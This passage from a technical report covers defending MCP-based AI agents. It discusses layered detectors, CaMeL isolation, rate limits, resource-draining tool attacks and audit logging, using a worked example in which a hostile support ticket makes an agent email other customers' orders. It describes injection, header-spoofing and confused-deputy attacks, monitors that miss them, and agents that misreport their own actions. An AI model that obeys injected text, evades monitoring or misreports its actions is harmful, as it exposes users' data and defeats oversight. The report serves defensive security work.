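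Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as a limited but useful part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks. They also found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the underlying problem, although simple arithmetic suggests that a few layers should be enough.

Let *m* be the share of attacks that each filter misses, and *k* the number of filters. If the filters fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is *m*^*k*. Three filters that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1³, or one attack in 1,000. Without independence, the calculation for three filters is

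P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both missed)

If the filters have learned from similar examples, a text that gets past one is more likely to get past the next, so each later filter misses more than 10% of the attacks that reach it. Suppose each filter misses 10% of all attacks, including 5% that none of the filters recognises, and that they miss the remaining attacks independently of one another. Three filters together would then miss about 5% of attacks, which is 50 times the 0.1% that fully independent filters would miss. Adding more similar filters would barely change this.

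Classifiers do share such blind spots. BIPIA includes injections that ask the model to do some unrelated, harmless-looking task. Liu found that, apart from PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA data, the best classifier caught 39% of these and the others caught 20% or less. An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by searching for texts that pass every filter. Protection then depends on whether such a text exists and how long it takes to find, and multiplying average miss rates doesn't measure either.

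Similar filters also add false alarms. If each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, and the system blocks any text that at least one of them flags, it will block almost 3% of harmless texts. In the company with a million tool results a day, that is about 30,000 false alarms a day, compared with 10,000 for a single filter.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they check different things. A persuasive ticket might fool a classifier, but its wording has no effect on a database permission. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes an extension to MCP that makes servers prove which capabilities they may offer and authenticates their messages. In the paper's tests, the extension cut the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. The remaining success rate is still high enough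 to matter. Even layers of different kinds can each have a gap, as the four that EchoLeak bypassed did.

### Restricting the agent after it reads untrusted text

A company can instead assume that some injections will get through and limit the harm they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. David C's rule of lowering the model's privileges to those of the text's author follows similar reasoning.

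CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the idea with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't call tools or give instructions to the planner. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call.

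At the shop, a staff member might ask the agent to answer ticket 5512. The planner would write a program that reads the ticket, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it to the customer. The quarantined model would read the hostile message, including its hidden request for other people's records. That request couldn't add a database search, because the planner wrote the steps without seeing the ticket. If the message caused the quarantined model to extract another customer's order number, the lookup might return the wrong record. But the record's label would list that customer as the only permitted reader, so the policy would block the email to the attacker.

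The separation alone would not have stopped that second attack, because it protects only the choice of steps. The labels and policy protect the data that passes between steps. Neither defence ensures that the content is true, so the attacker could still lie about a late parcel, and the agent might repeat the lie in a reply that the policy allows.

These restrictions make an agent less flexible. Many support tickets contain the information that determines what to do next, such as whether the customer wants a refund, a new address on an order, or both. A planner that can't read the ticket must prepare for these cases in advance or ask a staff member to approve a new plan. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their automated tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce an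 agent's usefulness. Classifiers can also make an agent less useful, as the fall in Gemini's completed tasks from 74% to 39% showed, but that loss comes from mistakes, which better classifiers could reduce. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes the loss of generality as necessary for a guarantee, and argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety.

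The guarantee also depends on correct software, labels and policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, such as errors that change which steps run next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and similar systems against attackers who know the policy. Such attackers might try to falsify a label, learn from the system's refusals or persuade the person who approves exceptions. The paper leaves open whether these defences would keep attack success near zero under a strong test of this kind.

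## Rate limiting: bounding speed, cost and damage

A rate limit depends only on counts, so the wording of a hostile text doesn't affect it. It restricts how much an agent can do after an injection succeeds, but has no effect on whether the injection succeeds. It also helps when an agent gets stuck in a loop without an attacker. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to limit tool calls but doesn't name a method, so developers have to choose one.

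### The token bucket

A common method is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to make a call, not the tokens of text that a model processes. The bucket holds up to *B* tokens and gains *r* per second. Each call uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses calls or delays them until a token arrives.

A period of *t* seconds can start with at most *B* tokens in the bucket and add at most *rt* more, so the number of calls in that period is at most

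B + rt

Suppose the shop sets *B* = 20 and *r* = 1 per second for its `query_orders` tool. An agent that has been idle can make 20 calls at once, which suits tasks that begin with several lookups. After that it can make one call per second. If someone floods the tool with 1,000 calls in one second, at most 21 get through. Over an hour the limit is 20 + 3,600 = 3,620 calls.

This protects the database from overload but does little to protect the data. If each call can return 100 records, an attacker who controls the agent could take 362,000 records in an hour without exceeding the limit. Removing the initial burst would reduce that total by only 2,000. Refilling the bucket once a minute instead of once a second would reduce it to 8,000, but staff would have to wait whenever the agent needed more than a few lookups.

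### What to count, and for whom

The shop can count records instead of calls, so that a query returning 40 records uses up 40 tokens. The same method works for money, the text tokens a model processes, and irreversible actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that operate computer networks, proposes four budgets for a task: tool calls, text tokens, time, and the risk of a harmful change. Risk is difficult to measure, so counting irreversible actions such as emails, refunds and deletions is a simpler substitute.

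Each limit also needs a key, which determines whose activity the limiter adds together. The shop might choose these limits:

| What the shop counts | Key | Limit | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to `query_orders` | Agent and tool | 20 at once, then 1 per second | Stop floods |
| Order records returned | Task | 10 | Limit theft through one ticket |
| Order records returned | Agent | 2,000 a day | Limit theft through many tickets |
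| Emails sent | Task | 2 | Limit irreversible actions |
| Spending on the model | Task | $0.50 | Stop loops and costly tasks |
| Spending on the model | Staff member | $20 a day | Stop one person from using the whole budget |

The per-task limits are the tightest because most tickets concern one or two orders. They would prevent the hostile ticket from exposing more than 10 records. A single daily limit for the agent would have to be high enough to serve all the shop's customers, so one ticket could use a large part of it.

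A rate limit has to be keyed to something the caller can't change. Every MCP request includes the client's name and version, but the client supplies these itself, so an attacker could get a full bucket by changing the name. Authenticated credentials are safer, but they don't identify a task, and the July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions to group calls by. The host can match calls to tasks, so it should either enforce the task limits itself or pass a task identifier to the gateway.

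Agents that create sub-agents can also escape a limit if each sub-agent starts with a new budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that runs agents and charges each use to the process responsible and to every process above it, so all the work an agent delegates counts against that agent's own budget.

### Spending limits and parallel calls

The shop often can't know what a call will cost until it finishes. If the software checks the budget before each call and subtracts the cost afterwards, parallel calls can exceed the budget. Suppose a task has $0.10 left and five sub-agents check the budget at the same moment. Each sees $0.10 available and spends $0.08, so together they spend $0.40.

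In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested sub-agents that shared a budget. They overspent in all 30 runs when nothing coordinated their access, and in none of 30 runs when they used an ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent check and update the budget at a time.

Another safeguard is to reserve the maximum possible cost before each call and return the unused part later. *Agent libOS* does this for model calls, and charges the full reservation if it can't determine what happened. However, large reservations can block work the budget could have covered. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Reserving enough is also difficult with models that reason before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that a cap on output length may not cover.

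### Limits on running work

A token bucket limits how often calls start, but not how many run at the same time. If each order query took a minute, the shop's bucket would allow up to 80 to run at once (the first 20, plus one per second for 60 seconds). A concurrency cap limits the number of calls running at once. With a cap of five, a sixth query waits until another finishes.

A timeout stops the client from waiting on a slow call, but the server may keep working on it. In the Model Context Protocol, a client cancels a call to a remote server by closing the response stream (*Streamable HTTP*, 2026). The specification recommends, but does not require, that the server then stop work as soon as practical. If the server keeps running the old query while the agent starts a new one, the timeout has added to the load. The server therefore needs its own time limit on database queries.

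A cap that counts only open requests can also miss long tasks. When it published the July version's release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that an optional extension lets a server answer a call with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress later. The request ends while the work continues in the background, so the server has to count unfinished tasks as well as open requests.

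A limit on chain length caps how many steps an agent may take before it must stop or ask a person. Extra steps become increasingly expensive because the model usually processes all the earlier tool results again at each step. If the first model call has *P* input tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* model calls process a total of

N × P + [N(N − 1) / 2] × T

input tokens. With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and twenty process 230,000. Doubling the number of calls makes the total about 3.5 times as large.

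Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this repeated processing in a small test in *Persistent Billable State*. They added 400 tokens of padding to the first result of a document search. The next three model calls each included about 400 extra input tokens, although the later search results had no padding. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214.

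Shortening the history is an alternative to stopping the task. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old tool results in full, deleting them and summarising them. In tasks where the results repeated the same facts, keeping them in full cost 21 to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising them. In tasks that needed earlier results, the agent completed only 2 of 12 with each of two model providers when the results were deleted. With short summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

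Automatic suspension stops an agent, a tool or a set of credentials after it reaches a threshold, such as a spending limit or a number of refused calls. The shop should first suspend the smallest part that contains the problem, usually one task. If any hostile ticket could suspend the whole support agent, an attacker could use the safeguard to shut down customer service. Suspension doesn't undo emails already sent, and stopping a task halfway may leave a refund issued but not recorded. A person needs to check what the agent has already done before restarting it.

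### Loops and costly tool chains

Many runaway costs don't involve an attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents that overspent between 2023 and 2026, from public reports about 21 software projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for projects with these problems, so the collection shows that overspending recurs in independently developed software, but it can't be used to estimate how common overspending is. It also leaves out closed products and incidents that companies kept private.

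An attacker can cause similar costs through a tool. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed the text of tools on MCP servers so that agents made a series of long, unnecessary calls before getting the result. The tools still worked, and the agents usually completed the user's task. Across six models and two sets of tasks, average output rose to between 66 and 658 times its normal length. The largest increase, for Mistral Large, was from 87 tokens per request to 57,255.

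The attack was hard to detect by checking for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave the full record of each task to two separate safety models. Each method detected less than 3% of the attacks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra calls looked like a required part of the task. The text was not dangerous in the way the safety models check for, and the final answer was often correct, so a filter on the answer would have found nothing wrong.

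The attack also slowed other users' ordinary workloads on the same hardware by about half on average. A company that runs its own models could therefore suffer an outage even though it doesn't pay per token.

The 658-fold increase is a poor guide to what a company would lose, because it counts output tokens and starts from a very short normal answer. Zhou and colleagues also ran their tests in a simulator, with tasks that normally needed only one tool. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, one request that produces 57,255 tokens would cost about $0.57, and 1,000 such requests a day would cost about $570.

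*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a related attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, using three commercial models. Output rose at most 16-fold, and a request cost 2.8 to 14.8 times as much as a normal one. The smaller factors may partly reflect a larger baseline, because even a normal request processed at least 13,000 input tokens. Some models also found shortcuts that avoided much of the extra writing. In the most expensive configuration, a request cost about $1.01 and the model didn't return the expected answer.

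Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who control the results of a tool that a company has already approved. At list prices, 51 of the 69 attack sessions with price data cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. Harmless sessions cost at most $0.025 each, although only nine had price data.

The attacks seem to raise costs mostly by making sessions longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared four-turn attack sessions with four-turn harmless sessions, the attacks added at most 31% to the cost. A limit on steps should therefore prevent much of the damage even if the company never identifies the malicious tool.

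Zhang and colleagues also built a defence that limited the size of the model's input, how much that input grew between calls, the number of further tool calls and total spending. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed. In a live test with an MCP server, it blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish.

The recorded attacks couldn't adjust to the limits. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack adapted to caps on tokens and calls by using as much of the allowance as possible, and still succeeded often with most models. The two studies are compatible because they define success differently. A cap can limit spending per session, but an attacker can still waste the difference between the normal cost and the cap. If the shop allows $0.50 per task and normal tasks cost $0.02, each successful attack can waste $0.48.

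Few public MCP projects include such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen server and connection projects and found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17. Only one project limited cost, and none had all four kinds. These figures don't cover limits that a company adds in its gateway or in its host, where Zhang and colleagues recommend enforcing them.

### Retries after a refusal

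Refusing a call can lead to more calls, because the model usually receives the error and may try again. Retrying helps if the model entered a date in the wrong format and can correct it. But if the server refused the call because of a rate limit, the arguments were fine, and an immediate retry will probably fail too.

Each retry requires another model call, which usually includes the whole conversation. If the shop's order server refuses 50 queries in a row, the refusals protect the database, but the shop still pays for the 50 model calls that produced the queries. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider collection, with 27 of 110 entries. However, two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the groups.

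Retries can also multiply. If the model requests a failing call three times and the client software tries each request three times, the result is nine calls. The model might also switch to another tool that reaches the same data, so a limit on order records should cover every tool that returns them.

The host can handle most of these cases without involving the model. The server can state in its refusal when the next call will be allowed, and the host can wait until then and resend the request. If the wait is too long, the host should end the task or pass it to a person. It should also count refused calls towards the task's limit on steps, so an agent can't keep retrying indefinitely.

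A retry after a timeout carries a different risk, because the first call may have succeeded. If `send_email` sends a message but its confirmation arrives too late, the agent may send the message again. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. The shop can add it by having the host give each intended email its own identifier. The email server then detects a repeat and returns the original result instead of sending the email again.

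The `id` field in an MCP request isn't suitable for this. A server can respond to a call by asking for more information, such as the user's confirmation. The client then resends the original call with the answer and must use a new `id`. A limiter that counts every request would also count this action twice, so the shop has to allow for that when it limits emails.

### Counting calls from HTTP headers

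The headers that the July 2026 version of MCP added let a gateway apply a separate limit to each tool without reading the message body. A request to send an email includes these two:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
```

The `Mcp-Method` header, which is mandatory for all requests, gives the request type, and `Mcp-Name` names the tool. The gateway can identify the caller from its credentials, find the bucket for that caller and `send_email`, and either take a token or refuse the call. Many companies could do this with software they already have. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal that introduced the headers, reports that 9 of 11 popular rate-limiting products support rules based on headers.

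The arrangement is safe only if the headers match the body. Suppose a malicious client puts `read_ticket` in the header and `send_email` in the body. The gateway would count the request as a ticket lookup, but the server would send an email. The client could send emails until it reached the much higher limit for reading tickets.

The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ or a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020 (`HeaderMismatch`). An injection alone shouldn't be able to cause a mismatch, because the model only chooses the tool, and ordinary client software writes both the header and the body. To cause one, an attacker would need to control the client or send requests directly.

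The gateway relies on the server for this check. Servers that follow older versions of MCP don't have to compare the two, so the specification advises gateways to check a third header, `MCP-Protocol-Version`, and reject requests that omit it or give an older version. A server might also advertise support for the new version without implementing the check. The shop can test its own servers by sending each one a mismatched request for a harmless tool.

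If the gateway applies each customer's rate limit using an account number that the client copies from the arguments into a header, an attacker could put another customer's number in both places and still pass the server's check that they match. *HTTP Standardization* warns that a model or malicious client may influence these values, and requires an independent check of the caller's right to use them. For rate limits, the shop should take the account from the caller's credentials.

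Headers also don't show how many records a call will return. If `query_orders` has an argument that sets the maximum number of records, the developer can copy that number into a header for the gateway to count. Otherwise, either the order server has to count the records or the gateway has to read the result.

### Single actions, slow theft and busy days

Some attacks need only one call. A limit of two emails per task still allows one email containing a stolen customer list, and a limit of one deletion still allows the agent to delete the wrong database. A cap on how many records the agent can read makes the stolen list shorter, but the agent can still read records it shouldn't. Permissions and human approval are better suited to controlling these actions.

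A patient attacker can also stay below the limit. Ten records a minute may look like normal use, but it adds up to 14,400 a day and 432,000 in 30 days, more than the fast theft took in an hour. The shop can add limits over longer periods. A daily cap of 2,000 records would reduce the 30-day total to 60,000, which is still a serious loss.

Comparing the number of records with the amount of work would be more useful. Looking up orders from 290 customers in a day would be consistent with handling 300 tickets. If the agent handled only 30, somebody should find out why it looked up so many, even though it was well below its daily cap.

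Attackers can divide their work among many identities. Suppose someone sends the shop 200 hostile tickets from different addresses, and each one gets the agent to return 10 records. Every ticket stays within its task limit, but together they reach the agent's daily limit of 2,000. That limit stops further theft, but it also prevents the agent from looking up orders for everyone else until the next day, so an attacker could use the same method just to disrupt the shop.

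The shop could also limit how many tickets it accepts from each customer, which would slow an attacker who needs many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 140 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, which would take four weeks at five tickets a day. But new email addresses are easy to create, so the shop might link this limit to something harder to obtain, such as an account with a paid order.

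Honest customers also arrive in bursts. If a storm delays hundreds of parcels, the shop may receive ten times its usual number of tickets in an afternoon. A fixed daily limit would stop the agent when customers most need it. The shop could queue routine tickets and let a manager raise the daily limit for a few hours. It could keep the limit of 10 records per task, because each ticket would still need only one or two orders.

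## What an audit record must contain

A limit on emails or records caps what a hostile ticket can expose, but the shop still has to work out afterwards what its agent did. Suppose a customer complains that a stranger knows their address and what they ordered last week. The support agent handled 300 tickets that day, and any of them could be the source. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that, until an incident makes them check, most enterprises assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

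The investigator's questions determine which fields the shop needs:

| Question | Fields | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User identity, and how the system verified it | Host |
| Which agent acted? | Agent identity and configuration | Host, checked against the agent's credentials |
| Under whose authority? | Permissions, who granted them, when they expire | Identity system |
| What had the agent read? | Source, author and copy or hash of each item | Host |
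| What produced the model's choice? | Versions of the model, system prompt and tool definitions | Host |
| What did the agent do? | Server, tool, exact arguments, time | Host and server |
| What did the controls decide? | Allowed or refused, deciding rule, human approval | Whichever component decided |
| What changed? | Result, and an identifier from the system that made the change | Server |
| Which other records belong to the task? | Trace identifier | Every component |

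No single component has all of this, so the shop has to assemble a complete record from several logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a payment goes wrong after several agents have worked on it, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

### Identity and authority

The audit record should take the user's identity from the company's login system, because a prompt injection could change a name that the model writes into a tool's arguments.

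Each agent also needs its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers give each agent unique keys or certificates. If five agents share one key, the order server logs the same name for all five, and for anyone who has stolen the key.

An audit record must show whose authority the agent acted under. A staff member may ask the agent to answer a ticket, and the agent may pass part of the work to a sub-agent. The agencies recommend forbidding unapproved delegation unless it has an expiry time and a recorded grant chain, which lists who gave which permissions to whom. An investigator can use the chain to tell whether a permission came from the staff member for this ticket or from an administrator who gave the agent broad access months earlier.

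MCP has no standard way to express such a chain yet. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that the protocol's authorisation assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for an absent user. MCP's two lead maintainers have made agent identity and delegation a priority for future versions. For now, each company has to design its own delegation fields, which may not match across products.

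### Arguments, results and decisions

The NSA recommends logging the exact arguments of each call and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. If the shop's mail provider still has the sent message, a matching hash confirms that the agent sent that text. If no copy survives, nobody can reconstruct a long message from its hash alone.

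A hash is even less useful for database results, because the data changes. An investigator who repeats last week's order query may get an updated delivery date and therefore a different hash. For sensitive queries, the shop should keep the result itself, or at least the identifiers and versions of the records returned.

A result without an error shows only that the tool reported success. To establish what changed, the shop needs evidence from the system that made the change, such as the mail provider's message number or the balance before and after a refund.

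*Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from the open-source Kubernetes project, gives an example of why one component's record isn't enough. An agent calls `send_email` with a social security number and a card number in the body, and the gateway blocks the call. The gateway's entry has the status `ERROR`, but the agent's entry for the same call has `OK`. An investigator who had only the agent's entry could easily conclude that the email was sent.

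The proposal also uses separate fields to record whether the gateway allowed or denied the call (`event.action`) and whether the check itself worked (`event.outcome`). The blocked email therefore has the action `deny` and the outcome `success`, so a search for successful outcomes would include it. Another field names the rule that decided the call. If the gateway refused a call by default because no rule allowed it, this field marks the refusal as built-in behaviour, so that investigators do not look for a rule that does not exist.

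The log should include refused calls as well as completed ones. The NSA wants logs to help detect authorisation failures and repeated or malformed requests. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts may be refused many times before succeeding.

When a person approves a tool call, the record should include who approved it, when, and what the screen displayed. If the record contains only `approved: true`, an auditor can't tell whether the approver read the whole email or saw only the recipient, or whether a setting approves every call automatically.

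### Versions of the model and the tools

A general model name may not identify the exact model that ran. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the requested model and the responding model, which in their examples are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. The record must also include the version of the system prompt, since changing the prompt can alter the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

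An audit record also needs to include tool definitions, even for tools the agent never called. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious tool's description caused the harm without the agent calling that tool. A log that stored only the definitions of called tools would have contained the genuine WhatsApp tool's definition and nothing suspicious.

The host should record the tool definitions it put in the model's context. Under the July version of MCP, a server specifies how long clients may reuse a list of tools, so the server's current definitions may differ from those the model received.

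### A full record and a thin one

Suppose the agent has answered the hostile ticket, number 5512, and the shop had no check on whose orders an email contained. This is a full record of the email call, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "action_id": "email-5512-1",
  "trace_id": "9f2c4b7a1d3e5f60718293a4b5c6d7e8",
  "requested_at": "2026-12-01T14:03:22.418Z",
  "completed_at": "2026-12-01T14:03:31.902Z",
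  "user": { "id": "staff-17", "verified_by": "company login" },
  "agent": { "id": "support-agent-2", "configuration": "v41" },
  "authority": [
    { "from": "it-admin-3", "to": "support-agent-2",
      "permissions": ["tickets:read", "orders:read:all", "email:send"],
      "expires": "2027-01-31" },
    { "from": "staff-17", "to": "support-agent-2",
      "task": "answer ticket 5512" }
  ],
  "content_read": [
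    { "tool": "read_ticket", "source": "ticket 5512",
      "author": "C-1042", "copy": "store/71a", "hash": "sha256:03be..." },
    { "tool": "query_orders", "source": "order database",
      "owners": ["C-1042", "C-2217", "C-3380"],
      "copy": "store/71b", "hash": "sha256:c41d..." }
  ],
  "model": { "requested": "model-a", "responded": "model-a-2026-10-14",
    "system_prompt": "v18", "tool_definitions": "sha256:77f0..." },
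  "call": { "server": "https://mail.shop.example/mcp", "tool": "send_email",
    "arguments": { "to": "c1042@example.com", "subject": "Your late parcel",
      "body": "store/71c", "body_hash": "sha256:e92a..." } },
  "policy": { "decision": "allow", "rule": "recipient-wrote-ticket",
    "version": "v12" },
  "approval": { "by": "staff-17", "at": "2026-12-01T14:03:29.610Z",
    "shown": ["recipient", "subject"] },
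  "result": { "status": "accepted", "provider_message_id": "m-60418" },
  "change": "1 email sent to 1 recipient"
}
```

A thin record of the same call might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:03:31Z",
  "level": "info",
  "client": "support-app/2.3",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "status": "ok",
  "duration_ms": 9484
}
```

The full record lets the shop search for the complaining customer's number, say C-2217, and find the task in which the agent read that customer's order. The investigator can then open the stored email body, confirm that it contained the order, and read the ticket that preceded the email. The record also points to two weaknesses. The policy allowed the email because the recipient had written the ticket, and the staff member approved it after seeing only the recipient and subject.

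The thin record shows only that a call to `send_email` ended without an error. From it, the shop can't identify the staff member, the agent, the recipient or the text, tell whether anyone approved the message, or connect the email to ticket 5512. With 300 such entries for the day, the shop couldn't tell which email leaked the order, how many other customers the leak affected or whether the agent was responsible.

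The email's body and the content read are kept in a separate store, and the full record gives their location there. The exact text remains available, but access to it can be restricted more tightly than access to the rest of the log. This partly addresses CIS's objection to logging sensitive content.

### Why the call doesn't reveal the cause

The email was the last step of the attack. The instruction that led to it arrived earlier, in the result of `read_ticket`, so a log that held only the email call would not show why the agent sent the email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

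A reference to the data an agent read may not be enough, because the data can change. Joudeh (2026), in *Observability, Cost Control and MCP Security*, tested an injection by changing one row in the database behind an MCP server and asking the agent a question. An attacker could do the same and then restore the row. The log would show which row the agent had read, but the row would contain harmless text. The record therefore needs a copy of what the tool returned at the time, or a hash of it to compare with an old backup.

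A long task may put dozens of documents in the model's context, and any of them could contain an injection, so even a complete list of what the agent read doesn't identify the one responsible. An investigator can start with documents that outsiders wrote and those that arrived shortly before the first unusual call. Details that appear in both a document and a later call, such as an address or an account number, are also useful clues.

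A confused deputy attack is harder to find in an audit log because the entries look normal. In a scenario from the six agencies, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log records these actions under the agent's trusted identity, so they appear legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

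The same is true of the shop's full record. A real staff member started the task, the agent had permission for every call, the policy allowed the email, and a person approved it. A search for failed logins or refused calls would find nothing. The identity fields show whose credentials the agent used, but not whose instructions influenced it.

An investigator can see the attack only by comparing fields. The task concerned one customer's ticket, but the agent read three customers' orders before emailing one of them. The shop can turn that comparison into an alert if the log records who owns each order. An alert based on the email call alone could not distinguish this message from any other reply to a customer.

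### What the model's reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The six agencies recommend monitoring this reasoning along with prompts, tool calls and decisions, and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

Logging the model's reasoning can save an investigator time. If the reasoning mentions a request in the ticket for two other customers' orders, the investigator knows which text to examine. Reasoning can also show that the model detected a problem, which a log of the calls alone would not show. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 identified some of the injections but followed them anyway.

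A model generates its reasoning from the same context as the rest of its output, so an injection can influence both. The reasoning may also leave out whatever changed the output. The agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions, and recommend checking agents' reports against independent system logs.

Reasoning can also be wrong without any sign of deception. A model might mistake the hidden text in the ticket for a staff member's request, the kind of confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, and write that the user had asked for the other customers' orders. The log would contain a clear but false statement about who gave the instruction. The host's separate record of the staff member's actual request would disprove it.

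A better test of cause is to repeat the task with and without the suspicious text. The investigator restores the same context, model version and settings, and replaces the real tools with copies that only record calls. Suppose the agent looks up other customers' orders in 26 of 40 runs with the text and in none of 40 without it. That would be strong evidence that the text can cause the behaviour, although it wouldn't prove what happened inside the model on the original run.

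A failure to reproduce the attack proves much less, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an injection works 0.5% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 40 repetitions is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

The investigator would probably see nothing unusual even if the ticket was responsible. The test also requires the full record, because the investigator can't rebuild the context without copies of the content and the versions of the model, prompt and tool definitions. Even with the full record, the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

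### Linking records without sessions

The July version of MCP removed session identifiers, so logs need another way to group calls. Some monitoring tools haven't been updated for this change. The examples in the Kubernetes proposal still include `mcp.session.id`, and a search on this field would find nothing for calls that use the new version.

Session identifiers were never ideal for investigations, because a task that used three servers could have three of them, and one long session could cover many tasks. A trace identifier works better because every component can record the same one for a given task.

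The July version documents how to send one. The host creates a trace identifier when the task starts and includes it in the `_meta` part of each request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-9f2c4b7a1d3e5f60718293a4b5c6d7e8-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01",
  "baggage": "user.id=staff-17,agent.id=support-agent-2"
}
```

The `traceparent` value has four parts, separated by hyphens: the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the step that made the request, and flags that include whether the sender may have recorded the trace. Each component keeps the trace identifier, creates an identifier for its own step and lists the caller's step as the parent. Software can then arrange the records as a tree, from the staff member's request down to the mail provider's reply. The tree shows which step led to which even if the machines' clocks disagree.

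Two other keys can accompany it. `tracestate` carries data for particular monitoring products, and `baggage` carries values that the application passes along. The Kubernetes proposal uses `baggage` for the identifiers of the user and the agent.

Adrian Cole wrote the proposal that added these keys to the specification, although some software development kits already used them. The names must be fixed because two components can't join their records if they look for the identifier under different keys. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that the identifier is in the MCP message rather than an HTTP header, so the method also works for local servers that use stdio.

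The specification documents these keys but doesn't require anyone to send them. If one server ignores the trace identifier, the records of anything it calls will be missing from the tree, so the shop should run a test task through each server and check that all the expected records appear.

Trace data doesn't prove identity either, because a malicious client can copy another task's trace identifier or put a different staff number in `baggage`. In the Kubernetes proposal, `baggage` values are meant to inform decisions such as authorisation and rate limiting, which is safe only if the gateway first checks them against the caller's credentials. Names that clients and servers supply for themselves, such as `support-app/2.3`, can help a developer find a faulty release, but they aren't evidence of identity.

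Other changes in the July version affect how an investigator should count and connect calls:

- If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the client must send the request again under a new request identifier. One intended email may therefore appear as two calls. The `action_id` in the full record stays the same for both, so the investigator can tell a repeat from a second email.
- If a server asks for confirmation before it sends an email, the question and the email belong to different requests. The server also can't tell whether a person or a program supplied the answer, so the record of approval should come from the host.
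- A server that needs to remember something between calls can issue a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol considers this more flexible than hidden session data. It also leaves a useful trail, but only in logs that keep the arguments.

### The end of MCP's Logging feature

The July version deprecated MCP's own Logging feature, which servers use to send messages to clients. It still works, but new software shouldn't adopt it. A version without it could be released on 28 July 2027 at the earliest (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, nothing inside the protocol replaces the feature. The recommended replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, `stderr`, the standard channel for a program's error and status messages.

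This is a small loss for auditing, because the server's developer chose what to send and the client chose how much to receive. Under the July version, a client that doesn't name a log level receives no log messages, as Model Context Protocol's *Logging* explains. The software kit for the programming language PHP defaults to `warning` on older versions, so it would discard the lower-level message that a successful email would normally produce.

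The replacements also have to be set up. Output to `stderr` is lost unless something captures it. Joudeh's server wrote a few lines to the container's standard output, and they weren't saved. The C# software kit already had OpenTelemetry support, but it creates records only if the developer has connected something to receive them. Connecting it took one package and eight lines of code. A company that connects it only after an incident can't recover the earlier calls.

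### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry describes an operation as a span, a record with a start, an end and named attributes. Its semantic conventions standardize the attribute names so that different products can read one another's data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one span for running a tool and another for calling a model.

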